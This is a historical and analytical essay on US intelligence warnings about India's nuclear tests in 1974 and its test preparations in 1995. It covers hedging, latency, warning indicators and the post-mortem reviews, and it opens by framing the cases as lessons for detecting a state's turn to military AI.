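# How intelligence missed hedging states' turn to nuclear weapons, and what that suggests for detecting a turn to military AI

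## What a warning about a hedging state has to establish

Nuclear weapons have spread to new states far more slowly than forecasters of the 1960s expected. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states that have at some time been able to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which produces the material for nuclear weapons. The ten states that have built nuclear weapons are among them. Another 17 had a weapons programme at some point but have not built a weapon so far, and only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had a weapons programme.

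A government worried about a hedging state wants its intelligence services to warn it of a move towards weapons while it can still do something about it. The United States has watched India for such a move since at least 1958, but had no warning of the nuclear tests India carried out in May 1974 and May 1998. Much of what outsiders know about this monitoring comes from the National Security Archive's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* (2006), a collection of forty declassified documents. Its editor, Jeffrey Richelson, finds that American analysts in the 1950s and 1960s were trying to work out whether India could build a nuclear device and whether it would. To act on a warning, a minister also needs to know when this would happen.

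### From reactor fuel to a bomb

A nuclear explosion needs fissile material, whose atoms split when a neutron hits them and release more neutrons, which split more atoms. In practice, that means uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, and concentrating it ("enrichment") means separating it from another form of uranium that behaves almost identically. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, but reactors that run on ordinary uranium fuel produce it. India's 1974 device used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied.

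To make plutonium, an operator loads a reactor with uranium fuel, most of it uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons and turns by stages into plutonium-239. The spent fuel is an intensely radioactive mixture of leftover uranium, plutonium and waste products. Workers carry it in heavy lead casks to a reprocessing plant, dissolve the rods in nitric acid and extract the plutonium in a series of chemical steps, as the Carnegie Endowment's *A Plutonium Primer* (2004) describes. The work needs thick shielding and remote handling, but it is still easier than enrichment, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), because plutonium and uranium are different elements and can be separated by ordinary chemistry.

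A first bomb takes so little plutonium that a research reactor can make enough in a year. *Technical Aspects of Nuclear Proliferation* (1993), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, estimates that a reactor makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. A 30-megawatt research reactor that runs nine days in ten therefore makes about 10 kilograms a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material isn't diverted to weapons, estimates that a first bomb takes 8 kilograms.

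A state can give a civilian reason for all of this, since separated plutonium can go back into reactors as fuel. Removing fuel after only a short time in the reactor is evidence against a purely civilian purpose, because a power company normally leaves its fuel in for a year or more. The shorter stay yields purer plutonium-239, which suits weapons best, although bomb-makers can also use less pure plutonium with more difficulty.

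A state that has plutonium still has to turn it into metal, shape a core, and surround the core with explosives that squeeze it evenly. It also needs detonators, a source of neutrons to start the reaction at the right instant, electronics to fire the weapon, and an aircraft or missile that can carry it. This work takes skill, but it costs much less than making the nuclear material, and engineers can do most of it in advance, as Iraq's did. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a competent designer could trust a simple fission weapon without a nuclear test, provided that the explosives had worked in trials with no nuclear material inside.

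### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Latency means having the materials, plants and skills to make a nuclear weapon without having made one. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* reports that participants in a 2014 workshop in Washington accepted that nobody can read a state's intentions from its latency alone. Some of them treated nuclear latency as one case of a wider "strategic latency", the potential for surprise in any powerful technology with both civilian and military uses, which would include artificial intelligence.

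Hedging means deliberately maintaining latency to keep open the option of building a weapon. In *Never Say Never Again*, Ariel Levite, later a senior official of the Israeli Atomic Energy Commission, set out the idea while trying to explain why the dozens of nuclear powers predicted in the 1960s had never appeared. He gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that rewarded restraint. But restraint was often partial, because many governments had hedged, which Levite placed between pursuing a weapon and abandoning the attempt. Some of them might one day resume the pursuit.

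The nuclear threshold usually means the point at which a state goes from being able to build a weapon to having built or tested one. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, instead use the term for a zone just short of that point. By their rough estimates, a latent state is more than two years from a weapon, a hedging state more than six months, and a threshold state three to six months. A state that has already made the parts is weeks or less away, which specialists call "a screwdriver's turn away". They also limit latency to capability that a state has built up unintentionally. A broader definition that includes deliberately built capability is more useful to a warning service, because a reprocessing plant looks the same in satellite images whatever its owner intended.

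Hedgers differ in what they are waiting for. *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), a review of the political scientist Vipin Narang's book *Seeking the Bomb*, describes his three types. A technical hedger is under no acute threat and develops the technology but goes no further. An insurance hedger is under threat but has a great power's guarantee, and will build a bomb if the guarantee fails. A state under threat with no guarantee is a hard hedger as long as its own politicians cannot agree on a bomb. In MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear*, Narang gives Argentina and Brazil as examples of technical hedging, Japan and Germany of insurance hedging, and Sweden and Switzerland of hard hedging. Analysts can use these types to decide whether to watch the threat, the ally or domestic politics. Shaw objects that Narang studied only states that had explored getting a bomb,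 so the theory does not cover the majority that never did.

A warning service looks for the turn, meaning both the decision to move from hedging to building weapons and the work that carries it out. *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation* (Narang 2017), a study with India as its main case, distinguishes three ways of doing that work: sprinting openly, sheltering behind a great power that has reasons to look away, and hiding. In a later book, Narang expects most future attempts to be hidden.

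### Decision, device, preparation, test

"Going nuclear" can involve up to four events: a political decision, the building of a device, the preparation of a test, and the test. They do not always come in that order, and a state can skip some of them. Levite and Dalton give several examples. South Africa was preparing a test site in 1977, before it had produced any highly enriched uranium. India exploded a device in 1974 but probably did not start stockpiling weapon components until the 1980s or early 1990s. Brazil dug two test shafts but never used them or built a weapon.

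The political decision may exist only in a few people's heads. India's planning for its 1998 nuclear tests stayed within a small circle of senior officials and ministers, according to Best's Congressional Research Service report, *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (1998). There may also be no single moment of decision to detect because, as Levite and Dalton point out, leaders can be divided or vague about what a nuclear programme is for, and their aims shift over the decades it takes.

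Building a nuclear device leaves some physical traces. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that making the fissile material gives outsiders their best chance of detecting a secret programme. Work on the other components produces far fewer signs, and an intelligence service might miss the assembly of a handful of weapons altogether. A hedging state's turn to weapons is therefore hard to detect, because the stage that is easiest to detect comes before it. The state has already made its material, or can make it, in publicly known plants for which it has a civilian explanation.

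Preparing an underground test requires digging, usually somewhere remote, and satellites can detect the earthworks. Milo Nordyke, an analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, put India's 1974 explosion at a depth of 109 metres and its probable yield at the equivalent of 10,000 tons of TNT. The Office of Technology Assessment estimates that distant instruments will almost certainly detect an explosion of that size, but by then it is too late for a warning.

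An indicator is an observable sign that is more likely if a state has made the turn than if it has not. A new reactor is a poor indicator because a state with no interest in weapons might well build one. Casting plutonium into metal is a better one because it has few peaceful uses, though Levite and Dalton note that no treaty forbids it.

### Strategic and tactical warning

Strategic warning is notice that a state can and may make the turn in the coming years, while tactical warning is notice that a particular act, such as a test, is coming within days or weeks. Intelligence officers do not all use the terms this way, and Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, found surprisingly little agreement inside US intelligence on how to define warning at all. The distinction used here follows a 2003 CIA essay, as summarised by Small Wars Journal, and is based on what the recipient can do in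 response. Officials with years of notice can move resources, make contingency plans and build new relationships, but with days they can only alert what is already in place or, in the case of a test, telephone the government concerned.

By this standard, Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 was a tactical surprise, because Washington had long known of Japan's designs on the Pacific. Davis also distinguishes tactical from strategic surprise in *Strategic Warning*, a paper from the CIA's school of analysis written after the September 2001 attacks, and asks what analysts can usefully do if surprise is inevitable.

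A hedging state's political decision to build nuclear weapons can come months or years before a test, which is too close for a long-range forecast and too early for signs at a test site. Outside pressure might also do the most good then, because nothing has been built yet and no leader has publicly committed.

### From a request to a minister's desk

Intelligence collection starts when someone asks for specific information. In June 1961 an interagency body, the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee, listed what it wanted to know about India's ability and inclination to make nuclear weapons, and the State Department sent the list to posts in South Asia and Europe. In March 1966 the department asked its embassy in New Delhi to report any information it found on five subjects, including activity in remote areas that might indicate a test site.

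The answers come from four kinds of source, and the National Security Archive collection has an early Indian example of each:

- *Open sources.* In April 1964 the US consul in Bombay forwarded an Indian press release on the opening of the plutonium plant at Trombay.
- *Human sources.* In October 1964 the CIA's Clandestine Service reported that India could develop a bomb but that its present government did not plan to.
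- *Imagery.* A US reconnaissance satellite photographed Trombay in February 1966.
- *Intercepted signals.* In August 1972 the National Security Agency used intercepts to describe two Indian atomic energy projects.

Only one of the four items, the one from the Clandestine Service, touches on a decision, and it was valid only while that government was in power.

Raw material then goes to specialists for exploitation, such as the examination of satellite images, and on to analysts who combine it with other information. The analysts' most formal product is a national intelligence estimate, a joint judgment of the US intelligence agencies. A "special" estimate answers one urgent question. In the October 1965 special estimate on India, analysts reviewed the country's technical capability and the pressures for and against a bomb, then tried to predict what its leaders would decide.

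*The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article from the US Army War College, describes warning as a four-part chain, borrowed from Thomas Mahnken, that runs from an adversary's action to a decision-maker. Any link can break. The watched state may hide true signs (denial) or plant false ones (deception). A photograph may go unexamined. Analysts may assume that the other government weighs costs and benefits as their own would, an error called mirror-imaging. A minister may read a sound judgment and not act on it.

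### What counts as a failure

When a warning does not come, governments usually order an official review, or post-mortem. These reviews tend to start by calling the case a "failure", a word that can cover very different records. American analysts were right about India's capability for decades. In October 1965 a special estimate foresaw that India might describe an underground test as peaceful, as it did in 1974. Two months after the estimate, the CIA's scientific office wrote that India could begin developing weapons whenever it liked. After the 1998 tests the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, said that his agencies had followed the programme closely for years but "did not predict these particular Indian nuclear tests". Senator Richard Shelby called it "a colossal failure". Both descriptions are fair, because whether the agencies understood the programme and whether they warned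 of the tests are separate questions.

The analysts' record is harder to judge on the decision itself. The CIA article of December 1965 also reported a belief that India had not yet decided to develop weapons. Yet *The Myth of Indian Strategic Restraint*, in The National Interest, says Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri started a nuclear explosions project after China's 1964 test. The analysts were wrong if permission to work on an explosive counts as the turn to nuclear weapons, but not if it counts as a more serious kind of hedging. By April 1966 they had reports of Indian research meant to shorten the time between a decision and a weapon, which is hedging almost by definition.

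An intelligence service can fail to warn of a turn (a miss) or warn of one that does not happen (a false alarm). Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, argues that intelligence estimates have often been too alarmist, finding an intention to build weapons in states that had little or none. Anyone judging a warning service therefore has to specify which question it got wrong, and whether it missed a turn or raised a false alarm.

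| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | Work begins at Trombay on India's first reactor | National Security Archive |
| 1962 | India fights and loses a border war with China | The National Interest |
| April 1964 | The plutonium separation plant at Trombay opens | National Security Archive |
| 1964 | China tests a nuclear device; Shastri's explosions project follows | The National Interest |
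| 18 May 1974 | India explodes a device underground at Pokhran and calls it peaceful | National Security Archive |
| Late 1980s or early 1990s | India decides to begin manufacturing weapons | Levite and Dalton |
| Late 1995 | US intelligence detects test preparations at Pokhran; no test follows | Best |
| March 1998 | A coalition under the Bharatiya Janata Party, which had pledged to "induct" nuclear weapons, takes office | Best |
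| 11 and 13 May 1998 | India carries out two sets of nuclear tests | National Security Archive |

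## Deciding what to watch: India's test of 1974

India's nuclear test of 18 May 1974, under the Rajasthan desert, surprised the US intelligence agencies, although they had been receiving reports of a coming test since late 1971. They had made little effort to check these reports. The evidence is in the National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011), a collection of declassified documents. Its editor, William Burr, thinks the test surprised the agencies partly because they were not looking for signs of one.

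The timeline inside India is less certain. Burr relies on George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment, who conjectures that India's leaders had come to support a nuclear explosive in principle by late 1971. On this account, scientists began concentrated work on the components in spring 1972, and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations that September. If Perkovich is right, the first reports reached Washington just as India's leaders were deciding whether to go ahead.

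### Why India was a low priority

President Richard Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, cared far more about the Vietnam War and relations with Moscow and Beijing than about India's nuclear programme. They saw little value in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and India's refusal to sign it did not trouble them. Relations with India were also bad. In 1971 India signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union and fought a war with Pakistan, in which the White House favoured Pakistan.

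American policy had meanwhile given India a new reason to test. In January 1972, State Department analysts wrote that there was "little doubt" Nixon's announcement of a trip to China had changed India's calculations, according to The Assam Tribune's *Nixon's pro-Pak, China tilt led to India's N-test*. India had lost a border war to China ten years earlier and could no longer count on American help in another.

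On 16 November 1970 the State Department gave India's Atomic Energy Commission a written warning, which Joseph Sisco later circulated in *SRG Meeting on Indian Nuclear Developments* (1972). The department held that nobody can tell a "peaceful" nuclear explosive from a weapon, so India would break its agreements if it made one with plutonium from CIRUS, the Canadian-supplied reactor at Trombay that used American heavy water. According to Firstpost, Indian officials replied that they did not intend to develop nuclear weapons but had wide scope to use nuclear technology for any peaceful purpose. American officials had therefore heard India's justification for the test long before it took place.

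### The reports of early 1972

Some of the secret reports that arrived around the start of 1972 said India would test in January, some said later in the year, and some said only that it was working towards a peaceful nuclear explosive. On 6 January the State Department asked its embassy in New Delhi for its view of the reports. Before the embassy had fully answered, the department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research circulated an assessment that India could easily test in an abandoned mine or a similar underground site, and that the US government had given fairly low priority to collecting the relevant intelligence. A "concerted effort by India to conceal such preparations", the bureau warned, "may well succeed".

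In effect, the bureau was warning its readers that an absence of evidence should not reassure them much. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an even chance that India is preparing a test, and then hears nothing. If the agencies would spot real preparations four times in five, the analyst's estimate should fall from 50 per cent to about 17. If they would spot them only one time in five, it should fall to about 44. By the bureau's account, the United States was closer to the second case.

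Canadian officials told the State Department in March that they had no sign that India intended to test, and the British said much the same in April. The Canadians added that India could not go ahead "without revealing some indication of their intentions", which was close to the opposite of what the bureau had concluded in January. If the bureau was right, the allies' lack of evidence meant very little.

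The American assessments were hedged too. The embassy thought a test unlikely in the coming weeks but saw "straws" that pointed to one eventually. For example, India had publicly acknowledged that it was studying how to test safely underground. In a second paper, on 23 February, the bureau thought it "entirely possible" that India had already assembled a device. But it still thought India was unlikely to decide to test in the next few months, and might not do so for several years.

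Canadian officials knew their Indian counterparts well but disagreed among themselves. James Lorne Gray, the head of Canada's atomic energy agency, had recently talked to Homi Sethna, who chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission. Gray came away convinced that Sethna opposed a test and that there was "no chance" of one while Sethna and Gandhi were in office. He also believed that preparing a test would take three or four years, while others at the agency thought India could produce a device within a year. Miller Hudson, the science attaché at the US embassy in Ottawa, suspected that Sethna had misled Gray.

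The Canadians also had harder evidence. About eighteen months earlier, around September 1970, what they called a "blackout" of Indian statistics on plutonium production had begun. It worried them enough that Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau directly warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. The blackout is a suggestive but weak sign that India had decided to build one. It began about a year before India's leaders settled on a nuclear explosive, by Perkovich's reckoning, and a state that only wants to keep its options open also has reasons to hide how much plutonium it has.

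In April the Canadians asked to see the American reports of an imminent test. The State Department refused, and told them only that the reports had enough "congruity, apparent reliability, and seeming credibility" to make it review its thinking. The Canadians had close contacts among Indian nuclear officials but, because of the refusal, could not compare the reports with what those contacts were telling them.

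The best guess of the year came from Ryohei Murata, an official at the Japanese embassy, who told the State Department in June that India had decided to test, could do so at any time, and would use a site in the Thar Desert in Rajasthan. He was right about the site and nearly right about the decision, since Indian scientists had begun building the components only weeks before. American diplomats in Geneva and Tokyo later sent cables casting doubt on the report, and officials discounted it because it was not the official view of Japan's Foreign Ministry.

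They had some excuse. Over the previous eighteen months, people had predicted tests before India's March 1971 elections, before the Republic Day celebrations of January 1972 and before a conference at Simla in June 1972, and none had taken place. But a rumour can be wrong about the date of a test and still be right that one is being prepared. Whatever Murata's standing, they could have checked part of the claim by searching satellite photographs of the Thar Desert for signs of work, even though photographs could not show whether India had decided to test. The desert is very large, so a search might well have found nothing.

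### "Roughly even"

In the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 156* (July 1972), Kissinger asked the agencies what an Indian test would mean for US policy and what positions Washington might take. As part of the response, intelligence analysts wrote special national intelligence estimate 31-72, dated 3 August.

The analysts thought India could explode a device anywhere from a few days to a year after deciding to. The range was wide because they could not tell how much preliminary work India had done. They also did not know whether the government had told its scientists to have a device ready. They expected very few people to know of a decision, and wrote that intelligence might give precise advance warning but that nobody could be certain of it. They had in mind a cave, a tunnel or a worked-out mine as the test site, and estimated that drilling a vertical shaft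 would probably take more than a year.

Their account of Gandhi's reasoning was good. They wrote that the choice would always be between "yes" and "not now". A test would be popular at home and would support India's claim to be a major power. Making a few devices would cost perhaps $10 million to $20 million a year, about 1 per cent or less of the defence budget. Most arguments against a test concerned foreign reactions, which were coming to matter less to India.

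The analysts then concluded that the chances were "roughly even" that India would test within the next several years. Burr summarises this as an even chance that India had already decided to test. In the copy of the estimate that Sisco circulated, however, the odds refer to the test itself, and the analysts put no figure on whether Gandhi had already decided. Officials at the time also blurred the difference between a test and a decision to test. David Schneider, who ran the State Department's India desk, told British diplomats in September that the odds were about even that India would decide to test.

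After the test, official reviewers complained of "waffled judgments" in the estimate and argued that its own findings justified odds of 60–40 in favour of a decision to test. The reviewers knew what India had done, and mixed evidence looks clearer in hindsight. But they had a point, because the analysts had called the short-term odds even after describing the case for testing as getting stronger and the main case against it as getting weaker.

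An estimate of 60–40 instead of even odds would probably have changed little. Suppose both figures refer to the chance of a test, "several years" means five, and the risk is the same every month. Even odds then imply a 22 per cent chance of a test by May 1974, when India carried one out, and a 60 per cent chance implies 28 per cent. Few officials who would do nothing at 22 per cent would act at 28 per cent.

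The exact odds also matter less for some measures than for others. As a rough rule, a precaution is worth taking if the probability of the event is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avert. Raising the estimate from 50 to 60 per cent therefore changes the decision only for measures that cost between 50 and 60 per cent of that loss. Examining some photographs was worthwhile at either estimate, because it costs almost nothing by comparison. The analysts expected public American threats to backfire, so the higher estimate did not justify making them either.

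Officials' use of the estimate supports the same conclusion. In his memo for a meeting on 4 October 1972, Sisco advised the Deputy Secretary of State not to dwell on India's capabilities and intentions, because the agencies already largely agreed about them. Most of the unilateral measures he listed were ones the United States had used since the mid-1960s, and poor relations with India limited their effect. He preferred to work through other governments, and wanted to approach the Soviet Union and China. He did not suggest watching India more closely. The agencies' full response had gone to Kissinger on 1 September and, by Burr's account, languished on his desk.

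The analysts' open questions would have been more useful to the collectors than a bolder estimate. The analysts had written that they did not know how far the preliminary work had gone or whether scientists had orders to ready a device. Each question could have become an instruction to a satellite operator, an embassy or a spy.

Twelve days after the test, diplomats at the U.S. Embassy in New Delhi wrote in *Indian Nuclear Capability and Intentions* (1974) that the estimate's evaluation of Indian intentions "looks very good in retrospect". They endorsed its judgments that India would not rush to build missiles and that foreign reactions would not be decisive. The analysts had also foreseen that India would prepare a test in secret, conduct it underground and call it peaceful. The estimate was decent strategic warning, although the analysts and the embassy both expected India to go on to build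 a small stock of devices, and Burr dates India's basic decision to produce nuclear weapons to the 1980s. The estimate gave no tactical warning, but the analysts had not promised any.

### Twenty months with less reporting

The analysts had suggested that private approaches well before a decision might work better than pressure after one. Perkovich dates Gandhi's approval of test preparations to September 1972, and if he is right, Washington had only weeks left to make such approaches. On 21 September, Schneider told the British that there was "no firm intelligence" of a go-ahead for the preparations. American reporting and analysis on the subject declined from October until the test.

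One good lead did come from John Pinajian, a scientist from Oak Ridge Laboratory who was representing the US Atomic Energy Commission in India. He wanted to run an experiment at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre in Trombay. The Indian commission had approved it, but the centre's director, Raja Ramanna, kept refusing him access. In April 1973 Pinajian told the US consul in Bombay, David Bane, that India "may well have decided" to test. Bane reported this to Washington as "subjective and impressionistic", but agreed that the Indians did not want an American looking around. A month later Pinajian got some access to the centre and noticed that the people responsible for experimental work were absent.

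Ramanna had a leading role in the test project, so Pinajian was right to be suspicious. The refusal alone was weak evidence, because relations were cold and laboratories turn visitors away for many reasons. Those reasons don't explain the missing staff as well. Secretary of State William Rogers knew of the consulate's report and asked for more information. The obvious next step was to find out where the experimenters had gone, but the 1974 reviewers counted the report among the leads that nobody had properly followed up.

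Weak signs can add up to a strong case if one office has all of them. Suppose that the plutonium blackout, Murata's report and Pinajian's experience were independent of one another, and that a decision by India to test would have made each twice as likely. Together they would turn even odds of such a decision into eight to one, or 89 per cent. The true figure would have been lower, since Gray's confidence and the silence from London were evidence against a decision to test. But a serious attempt to combine the evidence could have changed the estimate by much more than the difference between 50 and 60 per cent that the reviewers complained about.

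On 18 January 1974, four months before the test, the US embassy in New Delhi told Washington that India's deepening economic problems made an early test less likely than in previous years. It noted that there were no rumours of a test, unlike in 1972, but admitted that it knew little about the debate inside the Indian government.

Both of its reasons were weak. A lack of rumours is poor evidence when few people are listening for them. The economic argument assumed that hard times would make Gandhi more cautious, although the 1972 estimate had shown that a small programme would cost India very little. On the day of the test in May, the embassy sent another cable explaining that India had needed to offset the "gloom" at home, so the troubles cited in January as a reason not to test were now given as a reason for testing.

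### What the post-mortem found

Six days after the explosion, Daniel Graham, who oversaw the intelligence agencies' joint work for the Director of Central Intelligence, told the agencies' heads that a review was under way. The Intelligence Community Staff completed the review, *An Examination of the Intelligence Community's Performance Before the Indian Nuclear Test* (1974), in July. The reviewers blamed the low priority given to India's nuclear programme and poor communication between intelligence collectors and analysts.

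They found "no sense of urgency" about whether India was preparing a test, and suggested that the agencies may have been reflecting policymakers' attitudes. That seems right, given how little interest the White House had shown, and it makes it hard to blame the agencies alone for the failure. An intelligence service has a limited number of satellites, linguists and agents, and we should expect it to use most of them on what the president asks about.

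Low priority also made it easier for each office to leave the work to another. The reviewers found that analysts may have assumed that the "other guy" was mainly responsible for producing hard evidence of India's intentions. An embassy could report a conversation, a scientific office could count plutonium and an estimates office could weigh the politics, each doing its own job properly, while no office was responsible for judging whether India was about to test.

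The clearest example involves satellite photographs. Analysts had to ask the National Reconnaissance Office, which ran the satellites, to photograph a place. Someone then had to ask the National Photographic Interpretation Center to study the pictures. The reviewers found "a weakness in the imagery requirements system": analysts had specifically requested photographs and then failed to ask the centre to examine them. Burr infers that the government held pictures of the Thar Desert that nobody had searched for suspicious activity.

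Nobody outside government can say what those pictures would have revealed. If India dug a shaft for its device, and if the estimate was right that digging one takes more than a year, earthworks may have been visible from early 1973. But the 1972 analysts had imagined a cave or an old mine, so an interpreter who relied on the estimate might not have been looking for a new hole in open desert. Examining the photographs would not have guaranteed a warning, but it would have taken so little effort that the omission deserves criticism.

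The reviewers also found that the agencies had paid more attention to India's capabilities than to its intentions. This is understandable, because only a small circle knew Gandhi's intentions, and the agencies would have had to penetrate it to learn them. More money and attention would probably have improved intelligence on the test site sooner than intelligence on the prime minister's office.

Jeffrey Richelson, who edited the archive's earlier collection on India, told DNA India that the failure was due partly to American inattention and partly to successful Indian secrecy. The two causes are difficult to separate. In January 1972, the State Department's bureau had predicted that concealment might well work, partly because the United States was not trying very hard to see through it.

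### What changed afterwards

Graham wanted the Joint Atomic Energy Intelligence Committee to lead a special group that would draw up a specific collection plan for each of the countries most likely to build a bomb next. In August 1974 the agencies produced their first general estimate of the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1960s. By January 1975 Graham's staff had a list of five recommendations from the review, as the National Security Archive's earlier collection records. They concerned:

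- the priority of intelligence on the spread of nuclear weapons
- the importance of human sources
- making sure that interpreters examined the photographs analysts had requested
- closer links between technical analysis and human sources
- new methods of analysis

The same list records nine actions the agencies took in response to the review. But the Intelligence Community Staff's *Nuclear Proliferation and the Intelligence Community* (1976), finished that October, concluded that the recommendations had made little difference. The officials who set priorities for collection and analysis were still unsure how important senior policymakers considered proliferation. A separate study for the Defense Department by John Deutch, an MIT chemistry professor and later Director of Central Intelligence, questioned whether the agencies were "adequately focused and tasked on proliferation matters".

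This problem tends to sustain itself. Policymakers who receive few reports on a country have little reason to ask about it, and collectors who get no questions have little reason to send more reports. A rule about photographs can fix one gap, but someone must still decide which country to photograph. The reviewers of 1998 reached findings that Richelson calls "strikingly similar".

Much of the evidence is still secret. When Richelson published his collection in 2006, the government had released only a partly censored summary of the 1974 review and withheld all fifteen pages of the main text. An appeal later produced a fuller version, but with very large cuts, including the whole discussion of satellite photography. Censors also removed three of the actions taken by January 1975. They removed the identity of a source connected to Gandhi's secretariat, whom the embassy cited in January 1972.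 Outsiders therefore can't tell how good that source was, or which places the unexamined photographs covered.

India's own records have not settled when Gandhi made her decision. *The Imagined Arsenal*, a study of India's early nuclear programme, reports that a lack of archival evidence has hampered all sides of the long debate over how the 1974 test relates to the country's later arsenal. Until more evidence comes out, the date of her decision remains a conjecture, and so does any judgment of how accurate the reports of early 1972 were.

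## Reading a test site and using the warning: India in 1995 and 1996

In late 1995 American analysts noticed that India was preparing for a nuclear test at Pokhran, the desert site of its 1974 explosion. Their government had time to object, and no test followed. This is the one Indian case in which a warning came in time, but by acting on it the United States also showed India what American satellites were looking for.

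Outsiders can follow parts of the episode day by day, because Burr (2013) published thirteen declassified documents from a file of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The documents include some of the e-mails in which officials discussed the latest satellite pictures. The State Department withheld more than twenty other documents in full, so the record has large gaps.

### What a test needs above ground

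An underground nuclear test requires construction work. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Office of Technology Assessment, 1989) describes how American crews do it. They start with a shaft deep enough to keep the explosion from breaking through to the surface. As a rule of thumb, the depth in feet is 400 times the cube root of the yield in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT), with a minimum of 600 feet. For 10 kilotons, Nordyke's estimate for India's 1974 explosion, the depth would be about 260 metres. India had buried the device less than half as deep, so an analyst who expected Indian engineers to follow American practice could have looked for the wrong kind of drilling.

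The crew then lowers the device and its measuring instruments into the shaft, a job that can take up to five days. The instruments have to send their readings to the surface before the explosion destroys them, and a typical American test uses between 50 and 250 diagnostic cables for this. The crew then fills the shaft above the device with gravel, sand and solid plugs to keep radioactive gas from escaping. Engineers call this stemming, and it requires a large pile of material beside the shaft.

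Satellites can photograph the drilling gear, the cables, the pile, and the accompanying trucks and people. Trucks and people mean little on a range where the Indian army trains. A shaft at Pokhran was not new either, since Khanduri and Pew, in Business Standard, report a belief that India first dug shafts there in 1981. Cables are a better indicator, because an army exercise has little need for thick bundles of cable running to a shaft. But scientists might also need them for a weapons experiment without a nuclear explosion, and American officials could not rule out such an experiment in 1995.

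Stemming, or filling the shaft, is the best indicator of a coming test, because crews normally do it only after placing a device at the bottom. But by then the test may be only hours away, which leaves little time to act.

### "Clear as mud"

India had maintained the site for two decades, so analysts had to look for changes. A Washington Post report, which Burton (1995) entered into the Congressional Record in *India's Nuclear Ambitions*, described the main ones. Satellite pictures showed efforts to clean out a deep shaft, along with "possible preparations for instrumentation" of a blast. One official told the newspaper that this went beyond anything seen there before.

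The e-mails show how hard it was to interpret details in the satellite pictures. On 12 December officials were watching at least two spots. Somebody had rearranged the cables at one, and there was a lot of "personnel activity" at the other. The next day a thick cable seemed to have become two thinner ones, joined together. On 15 December the cables looked different again, though the satellite might have photographed them from another angle, and the writer called the picture "as clear as mud". The National Photographic Interpretation Center, which nobody had asked to examine the desert pictures before the 1974 test, was not sure of the explanation either.

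A bundle of cables could look different in a new satellite picture because a crew had separated it to connect it to instruments, which would mean India was getting closer to a test, or only because the satellite had photographed it from a different side. Another picture from the original angle might have settled the question, but analysts who think a test may be days away can't count on having time to wait for one.

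The same e-mail reported "lotsa trucks and folks" at a third drill site, along with what was probably a satellite television truck. Burr notes that the dish may instead have belonged to a system for sending encrypted messages by satellite. A television would suggest that the crew was settling in for a long stay, and an encrypted link that they had something secret to report. Either would be consistent with preparing a test but wouldn't show whether anyone had ordered one.

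Two specialists in satellite imagery later checked the story with pictures that anyone could buy. *Investigating the allegations of Indian nuclear test preparations in the Rajasthan desert* (Gupta and Pabian, 1997) considered nuclear, missile-testing, conventional and innocuous explanations for the activity. *Commercial Satellite Imagery and the CTBT Verification Process* (Gupta and Pabian, 1998) compared French satellite pictures from March 1995 and March 1996. The later picture showed new security perimeters, a branching line on the ground and many more vehicle tracks around the 1974 crater. An Indian satellite photographed the same changes in April 1996, which makes it hard to argue that somebody had doctored the French pictures.

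They judged the activity consistent with testing unconventional weapons, including nuclear ones. That supports the American officials' claim that something large was going on. But the two French pictures were taken almost a year apart, so they can't show which changes came before December. Nor could they have shown the cables, because commercial satellites of the time could not pick out objects smaller than about five metres.

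### Preparation without permission

None of these pictures could show whether Prime Minister Narasimha Rao had authorised a test, and the trucks and cables in them were consistent with either an imminent test or a distant one. An American official told the New York Times reporter Tim Weiner on 14 December that the test might be months or years away if India wanted scientific knowledge, but that "it could be this weekend" if its motives were purely political.

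A prime minister who only wants to keep the option of testing has good reason to let scientists prepare a site. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a one in five chance that Rao has decided to test. Suppose also that a leader who had decided to test would certainly prepare the site, and that one who only wanted the option would do so half the time. Seeing the preparations should then raise the analyst's estimate only to one in three.

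Rao was under pressure to test. Elections were due in the spring, scandals had weakened his Congress Party, and the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) accused him of timidity over nuclear weapons (Fair 2005, *Learning to Think the Unthinkable*). Negotiators also hoped to finish a treaty in 1996 that would ban all nuclear tests, and Indian scientists had data from only one explosion. But a test would bring sanctions while India was still opening its economy.

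American officials knew that Rao was cautious. In talking points for a briefing to Congress on 15 December, State Department staff wrote that they did not believe he had decided to test, but that he was under great pressure to do so. The satellite pictures could contribute little to this judgment about a politician.

### The protest and the leak

The department had decided not to wait for proof. On 10 December it told its embassy in New Delhi to arrange an urgent meeting with Rao's principal secretary, A. N. Varma. Rediff reports Strobe Talbott, then Deputy Secretary of State, as saying that officials authorised Frank Wisner, the US ambassador, to fly back from Washington and show Varma one of the photographs. Wisner did so, and warned that a test would "backfire" on India. American law required sanctions against any country in India's position that exploded a nuclear device.

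Robert Rochlin, a senior scientist at the arms control agency, doubted that this would be enough. In a draft paper of 11 December he wrote that if Rao had already decided to test, the United States lacked the leverage to reverse the decision, and all the major powers would have to intervene together. The department was already asking allies such as Japan to speak to India. It wanted to keep all of this private because it thought public statements would be counterproductive.

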